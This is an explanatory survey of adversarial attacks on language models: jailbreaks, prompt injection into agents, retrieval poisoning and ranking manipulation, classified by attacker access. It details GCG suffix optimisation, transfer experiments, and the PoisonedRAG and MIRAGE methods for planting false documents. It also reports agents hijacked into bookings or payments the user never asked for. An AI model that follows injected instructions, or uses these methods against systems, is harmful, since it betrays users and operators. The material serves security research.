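# Adversarial prompts and documents against language models: how attacks depend on query access

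## What the attacker can write, see and ask

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes, or finds by computer search, to make the model do something its developer or user did not intend, such as answer a request it should refuse or pay a bill into the wrong account. The adversarial text can come from someone other than the user, because many deployed models also read web pages, e-mails and database entries that strangers may have written.

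The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of these weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions in LLM applications. Both reach the model as text in one sequence. Older web software had a similar flaw, which attackers exploited by typing database commands into form fields.

Research on attacks against language models grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers in both fields sort attacks by what the attacker can find out before the final attempt. The victim is the model or system under attack, including any defence its operator has added. An attacker with a copy of the victim can compute which words to change, but one who can only publish a web page and wait for the victim to read it has to guess which words will work.

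### Where an attacker can write

In the simplest case, the attacker is an ordinary user of the system, who can type anything into the prompt and read every reply.

Another is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation and set the model's role. People often download these ready-made. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) describes an attacker who uploads one to a marketplace such as FlowGPT. A model given this prompt answers most questions normally but gives false answers to a few that the attacker has chosen. The attacker tunes the prompt beforehand through the model's application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a hosted model and receive replies. Scores on the target questions, measured by word overlap with the right answer, fell by up to 70%, and the attack cost about two dollars per target. It was not fully hidden, since two of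 the open models also lost about 20 points on ordinary questions.

An attacker can also write a planted document, which is a text the attacker puts where a model will read it later. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a collection for passages that match a question and paste them into the prompt. Agents, which are models that call tools in a loop, read whatever their tools return.

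Papers differ on how much the attacker can write. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker adds one document per target question but cannot change or delete existing documents. The study does not examine whether a real deployment would let an outsider add anything. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can edit one page that already mentions the business they want to promote, much as a hotel can edit its own site.

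### Four kinds of attack

A travel assistant might search for hotels, read their guest reviews, and recommend or book a room. Anyone with an account on the review site can plant text in a review for the assistant to read.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user gets the travel assistant to answer a question about stolen credit cards by presenting it as part of a story. *Prompt injection* places instructions in text the model processes, so that it serves the attacker instead of the user or developer. For example, a note to the assistant in a review makes it book a room the traveller never asked for. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the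 user. NIST uses the term more loosely and also counts as "direct prompt injection" some attacks in which the main user adds instructions to those of the application's designer.

Jailbreaks and injections also differ in what an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) points out that a jailbreak search can track gradual increases in the probability that the model opens with an agreeable phrase. An injection against an agent has to produce one particular tool call with exactly the right arguments. Most attempts score zero, and a more compliant model is not necessarily closer to making the right call.

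In *retrieval poisoning*, the attacker plants a document so that the victim system retrieves it and gives the attacker's chosen answer. For example, a planted review might say that a rival hotel has closed, which an assistant then repeats to travellers who ask about that hotel. The document must rank among the passages the system retrieves, and the model must then base its answer on that document rather than on the genuine evidence retrieved with it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which introduced the attack, reported success for 90% of target questions with five planted texts per question in a database of millions. It assumed that the attacker chose the questions in advance, and later work has tried to drop this assumption.

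*Ranking manipulation* changes the text about one item so that a model places it higher in a list. For example, a hotel's owner might post a review full of claims about awards to move the hotel from fifth place to first. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect as normalised rank gain, the number of places the item climbs divided by the largest possible climb. In a list of ten hotels, going from fifth to first scores 4/9, or about 0.44. The text doesn't need to contain instructions. In tests by Caville and colleagues, flat statements about rankings generally worked better than commands to the model, although the size of the gap depended on the model attacked.

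### What "black-box" can mean

An attacker with white-box access can read the target model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and compute gradients. A gradient estimates how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of the output the attacker wants. NIST's definition of white-box access also covers the training data and any defences.

An attacker with black-box access cannot see the victim's internals. The term doesn't specify whether the attacker can query the victim or what the victim returns. Three papers from 2026 all describe their attacker as black-box, but what the attacker can do and see differs greatly among them.

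*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on retrieval poisoning, describes the most restricted attacker. This attacker does not know the database's contents, the retriever, the language model, the system prompt, or the wording or topics of users' questions. The attacker inserts a single document, prepared using a genuine source text and surrogates, which are models the attacker controls and uses in place of the victim. The attacker receives nothing back from the victim at any point.

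AutoInject, the system in *Learning to Inject*, sits at the other end. Chen and colleagues give its attacker query access to the whole agent. After each trial the attacker learns whether the injected action took place and, optionally, whether the agent also finished the user's own task. They call the second signal a stronger assumption, realistic when the attacker runs the environment or when a developer is stress-testing its own product. AutoInject also trains its attacker model, the language model that writes the adversarial text, separately for each pair of user task and attack goal, so the attacker knows what the user asked for. (They study a transfer setting without live signals too.)

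The attacker of Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, falls between these. This person can submit candidate texts repeatedly but knows neither the user's request nor which defence the agent runs, and sees only a count of successes. For a candidate text $x$, an attack goal $g$ and a set $\mathbb{C}$ of user sessions that all read the same planted text, the count is

$$S_{\mathbb{C}}(x) = \sum_{c \in \mathbb{C}} \mathbf{1}[\,g \text{ happens in session } c \mid x\,],$$

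where the bracket is worth 1 if the agent carries out the goal and 0 if it does not. The reasoning is practical. A thief who redirects payments can count the payments that arrive but has no way of counting the ones that never came.

Other papers also use these terms inconsistently. *TASO* (2025) calls an attacker black-box even if it receives log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens) for up to 20 tokens through OpenAI's API. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, calls the same access "gray-box", and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also has a grey-box class for attacks that use such values. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, the black-box attacker may adapt prompts over many queries, whereas in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) it sends one prompt and sees one response.

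In retrieval poisoning, "black-box" often describes only the attacker's access to the retriever. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which adopts the threat model of *PoisonedRAG*, uses the term for an attacker who can neither read nor query the retriever but has picked the target questions beforehand. *ToxicRAG* is unusually explicit about the attacker's knowledge, describing its own setting as black-box but "not as knowledge-free".

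The label therefore gives readers very little information, and two success rates reported under it may not be comparable. A useful description includes what the attacker sends, what comes back, and what the attacker knew beforehand.

### The axes of access

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by the assumptions behind them. Its axes also apply to language models, with some adjustment.

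**Interactive queries.** Some attackers can query the victim before sending the final input, and others cannot. For example, a malware author may have to get past a classifier without ever testing against it. In a no-query attack on a language model, the attacker prepares the input without sending the victim anything. In a query attack, the attacker sends the victim trial inputs to help refine the final one. Rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion restrict queries. Testing planted documents adds a delay, because a new version may have no effect until the victim's index picks it up.

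**Detail of feedback.** An image classifier may return only its top label (a "hard label"), confidence scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them. For language models, the closest match to a hard label is success-only feedback, in which the attacker learns only whether, or how often, the attack worked. But a language model normally returns a whole reply, which can contain a ranking, a reason for refusing or a hint about which defence was triggered. Text-only feedback, meaning the reply without scores, is therefore a separate level. Score feedback, such as token probabilities or a classifier's confidence, is the next level up. The 20 log probabilities in *TASO* correspond to scores for the top few labels, and a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary would correspond to scores for all of them.

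**Quality and quantity of auxiliary data.** Suya and colleagues grade the attacker's own data by how far it overlaps with the victim's training data, and by whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. They place proprietary systems like GPT-4 at the no-overlap end. For a language model in use, the more relevant data are probably samples of its everyday inputs, such as travellers' questions, genuine reviews and texts that worked on similar systems. Small amounts can be enough. Pham and Le tuned each poisoned system prompt on 10 paraphrases of the target question and 20 ordinary questions.

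**Pretrained models.** An attacker with no data can still download a pretrained model as a surrogate and benefit indirectly from the data it was trained on. Suya and colleagues made access to such models a sub-axis, but cautioned that they may not exist in security-critical fields. Pretrained language models are plentiful, so what matters is how closely the surrogate resembles the victim.

Attacks on language models also differ in three other ways that matter. One is the attacker's *knowledge of the user's question*. An image attack starts from an image the attacker already has, but the author of a planted document may not know what the user will ask. In MIRAGE, Chen and colleagues compare twelve earlier methods and variants of retrieval poisoning. Six require the exact question, five require its topic, and one requires neither but needs the retriever's gradients and knowledge of other documents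 in the database. Knowing the exact wording is a large advantage, since the black-box version of PoisonedRAG gets its document retrieved by putting the question at the top.

Attackers also differ in their *knowledge of the defence*. Nasr and colleagues follow the convention in computer security that the attacker knows how the system works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. They ask whether an adaptive attack, one designed or optimised against that particular defence, can break it at all. The AutoDojo attacker has only general knowledge of the families of defence in the public literature.

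More information of this kind does not always help the attacker. Ma and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o-mini agent behind PIGuard, a filter that deletes sentences it classifies as injections. When they told the model writing the attacks why each attempt had failed, and gave it details such as PIGuard's scores, the attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The revised texts got past the filter more easily but had less effect on the agent. The figures come from single runs, so the drop is suggestive at most.

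The last addition is *access to a fine-tuning service*, where customers upload examples and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. NIST groups this with open weights because both let an attacker change the model's parameters. AutoDojo and the 2026 survey of jailbreak robustness both exclude it. It is hard to place in a ranking by feedback, because the attacker can experiment on a changed model but can't see the original weights.

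### From no queries to full weights

In the table below, the author of a planted hotel review wants the travel assistant to recommend and book one particular hotel.

| Access to the victim | What the attacker gets back | What the review's author can learn | Assumed, for example, in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | Nothing before the final attempt | How the review fares on a surrogate, with guessed questions | MIRAGE, by Chen and colleagues |
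| Queries, success-only feedback | Whether, or how often, the attack worked | How many bookings each version of the review brought in | AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues |
| Queries, text-only feedback | The full reply | Where the hotel ranks and what reasons the assistant gives | SIREN, by Caville and colleagues |
| Queries, score feedback | The reply or label, with probabilities | Whether a new wording made the hotel's name more probable, even if a rival still came first | *TASO*, for proprietary models |
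| Fine-tuning service | A private, altered copy of the model | How that copy treats the review after training on chosen examples | Model control, as defined by NIST |
| Full weights | Weights, internal states and gradients | Which words in the review to change, and in which direction | The white-box setting of Nasr and colleagues |

An attacker with the least access posts one review without being able to test it on the real assistant. The attacker can test it only on other models, with invented travellers and questions, and may never find out whether the real assistant retrieved it.

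A count of bookings gives the attacker useful but imprecise feedback. Three bookings in a week could mean that the wording works on most travellers who asked about that city, or on only a few of many, and some guests would have come anyway. It also helps if the attacker can match outcomes to requests. When Ma and colleagues replaced the pooled count with a separate yes or no for each user request, success on their 140 travel tasks, again with PIGuard in place, rose from 8.6% to 15.7%, or from about 12 successes to 22.

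The author can open the assistant as a customer and ask for the best hotels in town, which is enough to turn success-only feedback into text-only feedback. Caville and colleagues tested a closely similar setup on two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their attacker model edited one retrieved page, saw the resulting ranking and revised the edit, for up to 20 rounds. The target reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, and the winning edits succeeded again in fresh sessions about 80% of the time on average. Every round used the same stored set of pages, so the study did not test whether a live search would still retrieve an edited page.

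Score feedback helps most when edits don't yet change the visible reply. Suppose the assistant has a 2% chance of naming the hotel first, and a new sentence raises it to 5%. The ranking will usually look the same, so an author who sees only the text would have no reason to keep the sentence.

A fine-tuning service is less directly useful here, because the author can train a private copy of the model to favour the hotel, but travellers still use the provider's original.

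An attacker with a model's full weights may still not know the system prompt, because an assistant can run on a public model and keep its prompt private. Nimase and colleagues tested this on product and document rankings, with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker. Token strings that white-box methods had optimised on the ranker's weights, under a different prompt, gained only 0.013 to 0.031 in normalised rank. The six best styles of plain rewriting, by a model with no access to the ranker, gained 0.079 to 0.125, and a search that queried the deployed system gained the most. The table's rows are ordered by what the attacker can see, so their order is a poor guide to how well a given method will do. An attacker with full weights could also use any of the methods that need less access, but the published white-box methods did not transfer well to an unfamiliar prompt.

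### Counting successes and queries

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals achieved under a stated number of attempts and a stated judge. For jailbreaks, *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big(C(\mathrm{LLM}(x)) = 1\big).$$

Here $D$ is a set of harmful requests, $\mathrm{LLM}(x)$ is the victim's reply to request $x$, and the judge $C$ returns 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. If 30 of 100 requests get an unsafe reply, the ASR is 30%.

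The judge in that paper is another language model, GPT-4, which sees only the reply. Other attacks allow stricter checks. AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks that both AutoInject and AutoDojo use, has a program that checks whether the injected action took place, and Caville's team counted only first place as success. The same hotel review would have a different success rate depending on whether success meant that the assistant mentioned the hotel, ranked it first or booked it.

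The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, at least one of $k$ attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A text that works 5% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. Real attempts are rarely independent, but an attack success rate (ASR) reported without the number of tries is still close to meaningless.

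The query budget is the number of calls an attack may make to the victim, including calls made while training an attacker model. Budgets vary widely. Caville and colleagues allowed 20 rounds per trial. AutoInject may use up to 260 evaluations for each pair of user task and attack goal, or at most 246,740 for the full benchmark of 949 pairs. For GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a white-box method, Nasr and colleagues cite 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to optimise one short string.

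The unit of a query budget needs to be defined as carefully as the number. Each round of AutoDojo places one new text, which several user sessions then read, so six rounds require more than six calls. Computation on other models does not count towards the budget, even when there is a lot of it. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, each finished request goes to the victim once, but constructing it can involve separate calls to auxiliary models.

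## Attacks made without querying the victim

An attacker who can't query the victim can reuse text that has already worked on other systems, such as jailbreaks posted online, or develop an attack on a surrogate model. The attacker can test the surrogate as often as they like, and can compute its gradients if its weights are public. Both approaches rely on the victim reacting as some other model did. Training a surrogate on the victim's own replies requires queries, so a later section covers it.

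### Hand-written templates

The simplest no-query attack is a hand-written template, a fixed text with a gap for the attacker's goal. Someone develops it by trial and error on whatever models are available, and others copy it, fill in the gap and send it. A jailbreak template might tell the model how to begin its answer, and an injection template might be disguised as an urgent notice from an administrator. Using a template takes no computation and no technical skill.

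How well a template works depends heavily on the victim. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a one-line template that asks the model to open with an agreeable phrase. It worked nearly every time on Pythia-12B, an open model. On GPT-4 it raised the success rate only from 8.0% to 13.1%, and it never worked on two versions of Claude.

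Injections vary in the same way. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested perhaps the plainest possible injection, which just states the attacker's goal as an instruction. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it succeeded in about 25% of trials in a simulated Slack workspace and 20% in a simulated bank, but almost never in the office or travel tasks. More elaborate texts posing as orders from an administrator often hijacked Qwen3-4B on the first try. GPT-5 mostly ignored them and carried on with the user's task. The few injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary contents of the document it was reading, such as payment details in a bill.

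How well a template works on one model is weak evidence of how well it will work on another. Hofer and colleagues cite a large public red-teaming competition in which 95 attacks that worked against Qwen failed against every closed model. Publishing a template also makes it less effective, because developers can read it. Zou and colleagues showed their results to the affected companies before publishing and expected the examples in their paper to stop working.

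### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou and colleagues, uses a search instead of a human writer. It looks for a suffix, a short string of tokens the attacker adds to the end of a request the model would normally refuse. The search needs gradients, so a no-query attacker runs it on a surrogate model and sends the victim only the finished suffix.

The attacker first chooses a target string, the words that should start the model's reply. Zou and colleagues used an agreeable opening that restates the request, reasoning that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually go on to answer. They did not target a full harmful answer, because many different answers would serve and fixing one would tie the suffix to a single request. They also found it risky to target a single agreeable word, since a suffix could produce that word by changing the subject,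 for example by asking for a joke.

The loss measures how far the surrogate is from producing the target. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $y^\star_1,\dots,y^\star_H$ are the tokens of the target string, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(y^\star_{1:H}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log p(y^\star_h \mid x_{1:n},\,y^\star_{1:h-1}).$$

The loss is about 6.9 when the target has a probability of 0.1% and about 0.7 when the probability is 50%. The search changes only the suffix to lower this loss.

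The difficulty is that tokens are discrete. Nobody can move a word slightly in a useful direction, and trying every replacement at every position would take too long. GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist. It represents the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector $e_i$, a list with one entry for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, all zero except for a 1 at the current token. The gradient $g_i=\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ then has one number per possible token, and replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by roughly

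$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_{i,b}-g_{i,a}.$$

Since $g_{i,a}$ is the same for every candidate $b$, the most promising replacements are the $k$ tokens with the most negative $g_{i,b}$.

This estimate is crude because it treats swapping one token for another as a small step. GCG therefore tests a sample of the shortlisted swaps on the surrogate. In the main experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and $k$ was 256, which gave 5,120 possible single-token swaps at each step. The algorithm picked 512 of these at random, ran each altered prompt through the surrogate, and kept the one with the lowest loss. It then computed new gradients and repeated the process, for 500 steps in total.

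An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in almost the same way but chose one position in advance at each step and tested swaps only there. GCG could test swaps anywhere in the suffix, which made it much more effective. With full access to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search, against 35% for AutoPrompt.

A suffix for an unknown victim should not depend too closely on one request or one surrogate. Zou and colleagues therefore searched for one suffix that lowered the total loss over 25 requests and several surrogates. They scaled each gradient to the same length before summing, and introduced a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. Surrogates that divide text into the same tokens are convenient because their gradients refer to the same list of replacements and can be summed directly.

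### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, and a third on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. All these models are now old, and the results matter mainly as the first strong evidence that automatically generated jailbreaks could transfer to other models.

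| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written agreeable opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

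People usually quote the bottom row, which counts a success if any of four suffixes worked, the fourth being the other three joined together. PaLM-2 also had eight chances to answer each time. A single suffix did much worse, and on GPT-4 the suffix made using more surrogate models did slightly worse than the better of the two made using Vicuna alone.

The judge may also have been lenient. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a scoring method adopted from Zou and colleagues, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of about thirty stock phrases, most of them typical of refusals. This check would count a useless, rambling reply as a success and a harmful reply containing the word "illegal" as a failure. But Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request and mention that this can take human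 judgement, so it is hard to tell how much the phrase list affected the figures.

### Why some suffixes transfer

The suffixes may transfer better when the surrogate resembles the victim. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, and the suffixes transferred best to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Zou and colleagues noted that attacks on image classifiers also transfer better between a model and its imitation than between independent models. They suggested testing the idea by building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4. The low figure for Claude 2 may also have another cause, because its chat interface seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model.

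A suffix can also overfit the surrogates. During one 500-step run, the success rate on black-box models rose for roughly the first half and then started to fall, while the loss on the surrogates levelled off. An attacker who can't query the victim can't tell when this decline begins. The best they can do is hold back another surrogate, test the suffix on it periodically, and hope that the victim behaves similarly.

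Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined the models' internals to explain why suffixes transfer. For each of four small or medium-sized open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. Much of their analysis concerns transfer between requests on the same model, and it relies on an earlier finding about how models represent refusal.

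When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these over harmful prompts, average them over harmless ones, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}^{\text{harmful}}_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}^{\text{harmless}}_j.$$

The result $\mathbf{v}$ is known as the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix $s$ moves a request $p$ against this direction, which they call the suffix push:

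$$\Delta_{p,s}=\langle\mathbf{a}_p,\mathbf{v}\rangle-\langle\mathbf{a}_{p+s},\mathbf{v}\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which here measures how strongly the activations point towards refusal. A large push means that the suffix makes the model's internal state much less like its usual state on a harmful request.

Suffixes transferred more often when they pushed the model's activations further away from the refusal direction, or when they were aimed at requests that barely activated that direction on their own. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, by an amount that varied between models. Similarity of meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of transfer, accounting for at most 4.8% of the variation in success across 990,000 combinations per model. Some suffixes failed on the request that GCG had optimised them for but worked on others.

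Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was hard to jailbreak, transferred better to the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. This may be because a suffix strong enough to overcome a well-defended surrogate is stronger than an easier victim requires. Transfer is therefore harder for an attacker whose surrogates are easier to jailbreak than the victim, as is usually the case when open models are used to attack a leading commercial one. The refusal direction doesn't help, because measuring how far a suffix pushes the victim along that direction requires the victim's activations.

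### Injections against tool-using agents

Hofer and colleagues tested GCG on a harder task, getting an agent to make a particular tool call. They took five user tasks and four attack goals from each of the four AgentDojo environments, which gave 80 pairs. GCG optimised 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, over 800 steps. They also had to choose a new target string. The exact tool call worked poorly because it is long and a single wrong character breaks it. In a smaller test, a plain sentence in which the agent announces the action succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the exact tool call.

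They compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which an attacker model writes injections and revises them based on the victim's replies. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP reached an attack success rate of 45.2% and GCG reached 24.1%, each using one injection text for many tasks. TAP succeeded nearly twice as often even though it saw only the model's replies and tool calls, while GCG had access to its gradients.

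That gap depended on the model TAP used to write its injections, however. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, TAP's success rate with one text for many tasks fell to 10.7%, well below GCG's. The gradients also seem to have contributed very little to GCG's results. In a test on two of the four environments, GCG succeeded about 33% of the time with random token proposals, against 25% with the standard gradient-ranked ones. Most of GCG's benefit on this task may come from trying many swaps and keeping the best.

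Both headline figures come from attacks with access to the victim, since TAP queried it and GCG had its weights. The no-query result comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers sent GCG injections made on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, to seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

| Model receiving the injection | Optimised for one task | Optimised for many tasks |
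|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Size alone can't explain the pattern. The injections still worked at least a quarter of the time on Qwen3-235B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters as the surrogate, but they largely failed on models outside the Qwen family. Injections optimised for many tasks transferred better than those optimised for one. They succeeded less often on the surrogate itself, but kept about three quarters of their success rate on Qwen3-32B, compared with two fifths for the single-task injections.

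The attacks transferred poorly partly because GPT-5 was hard to attack even with queries. TAP, querying GPT-5 directly, succeeded in only 4.7% of trials, although at least one of four runs succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting, which defeats an injection that needs the agent to act alone. Another possible reason is that Hofer and colleagues used a single surrogate. They acknowledge that optimising over several might have improved transfer, as it did for Claude 1 in 2023.

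### What a planted document has to do

A document planted in a RAG system works only if it ranks among the top $k$ passages for the question (the *retrieval condition* in *PoisonedRAG*) and the model then gives the attacker's chosen answer (the *generation condition*).

If $R$ is the event that the system retrieves the document and $G$ the event that the answer changes as the attacker wants, the chance of success is

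$$P(R \text{ and } G)=P(R)\times P(G\mid R).$$

Suppose a planted review falsely reports that a rival hotel has closed. Travellers ask an assistant 100 questions about that hotel, and it retrieves the review for 80 of them. If it repeats the false claim in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds on $100\times0.8\times0.6=48$ questions. The attacker could fill the review with likely questions so that the assistant retrieves it 95 times. But if the assistant repeats the claim from this clumsier text in only 45% of those cases, the attack succeeds on about 43 questions.

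*PoisonedRAG* deals with this conflict by splitting each planted text into two parts. The first carries the false information, written so that a model given only this part would produce the attacker's chosen answer. The second is meant to get the text retrieved. A retriever turns the question and every document into vectors and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. An attacker who can read the retriever's parameters can optimise the second part directly, while other attackers use a copy of the question.

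The attack needs no queries, and with five planted texts per question it succeeded for 97% of target questions on Natural Questions, a collection of about 2.7 million passages. The five other attacks tested each succeeded for less than 70%. But five planted texts can outnumber the genuine ones when a system retrieves only a few passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that plants only one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. In both methods, the attacker still has to know each question in advance to write a text for it.

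### MIRAGE: guessing the questions

MIRAGE, by Chen and colleagues, uses a set of guessed questions instead of a known one. The attacker rewrites a real document, such as a medical abstract, to change one fact or many.

A language model first lists the document's factual claims. It then writes 18 questions about each claim, three in the style of each of six kinds of reader: a novice, a learner, an explorer, a critic, an expert and an analyst. Chen and colleagues based the six kinds on a 1987 study of how people search for information. The same model drafts the false document, keeping the original's style and adjusting the surrounding details to fit the new claim.

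Next, the model works a few of these questions into the draft's prose. It uses six questions, one from each kind of reader, to attack a single fact, or one question per claim to attack the whole document. This brings the document closer to likely questions in the retriever's vector space without an obvious question pasted at the top. Because the guessed questions come from the true document, they can bring true statements back in and undo the attack. The model therefore has to keep the false draft fixed and fit the questions around it.

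The last stage is a loop that improves the draft using two surrogates, one for each condition. A surrogate retriever measures how close the document is to a sample of six guessed questions, one per kind of reader. A surrogate language model then answers one of those questions with both the true and the false document in front of it, and a judge model decides whether the answer supports the false claim. This test runs twice with the documents in opposite orders, since models can favour whichever text comes first. With both results rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the score of a document $d$ is

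$$S(d)=\tfrac12\,\widehat S_{\text{retrieval}}(d)+\tfrac12\,\widehat S_{\text{misleading}}(d).$$

A language model revises the drafts without using gradients. It compares the best and worst drafts so far, along with their scores and the judge's reasons, and explains the difference. It then turns the explanation into editing instructions and uses them to write six new drafts. The loop runs for at most 20 rounds, so it can score 120 drafts, but it stops early after three rounds without improvement.

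### How well MIRAGE worked

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on biomedical abstracts (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and articles about news events (TiEBe), with 1,000 trials on each. In every trial they added one false document to the collection, asked a question and then removed the document. The attack had not used these questions, which came from the original datasets. The victim used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to retrieve five documents and GPT-4o mini to answer. The surrogates were different models, bge-m3 for retrieval and gpt-oss-120b for the answers.

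The researchers report how often the answer changed as a share of the trials in which the system retrieved the document, so multiplying this rate by the retrieval rate gives the joint success, as above. The table gives the results for MIRAGE and, for comparison, the joint success of two simpler attacks that also planted one document each and worked only from the questions MIRAGE guessed.

| Dataset and target | MIRAGE: retrieved | MIRAGE: answer changed once retrieved | MIRAGE: both | PoisonedRAG: both | Injection template: both |
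|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, one fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 39.2% | 23.2% |
| FinQA, one fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| TiEBe, one fact | 100.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 54.3% | 26.6% |
| BioASQ, whole document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| FinQA, whole document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| TiEBe, whole document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 11.8% | 10.2% |

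MIRAGE came first in every row, but its lead over a far simpler attack ranges from half a percentage point to 20 points. The gap between attacking one fact and attacking a whole document is larger than most gaps between methods.

The single-fact results also rest on an assumption that favors the attacker. The model that wrote the guesses was given the correct answer to the real question, though not the question itself, so it had to guess only the wording and not which fact the user would ask about. This is realistic for an attacker who cares about one fact, as long as the figures are read as success rates among people who ask about that fact. The whole-document rows, where the attack worked less than a fifth of the time, are a better guide for an attacker who doesn't know which fact will come up.

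GCG is not in the table because the victim hardly ever retrieved its documents. In this comparison, the planted text was only the optimised string, and there was no reason for that string to resemble anyone's question. The result shows that such strings work poorly as planted documents, but it is little evidence of how well GCG works as a jailbreak.

A test on BioASQ that added the parts of MIRAGE one by one showed a trade-off between getting a document retrieved and getting it to change the victim's answer. Without the reward for misleading the surrogate, the victim retrieved 80.3% of the documents and changed its answer in 61.4% of those cases, so 49% of the documents succeeded at both. Adding that reward lowered retrieval to 75.7% but raised the share that succeeded at both to 59%.

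Something similar happens when the victim reads more documents. Chen and colleagues describe this as a defence that weakens the attack somewhat, because true documents dilute the false one. With 20 documents instead of five, the false one changed the answer in 62.8% of the cases in which the system retrieved it, down from 78.3%. But the system now retrieved it more often, 95.1% of the time, so the attack still succeeded in about 60% of all cases. Adding documents that state the correct answer in different words helped more. With five correct documents in the collection, the system retrieved the false one less often, and the false one changed the answer in 63.0% of the cases in which it was retrieved.

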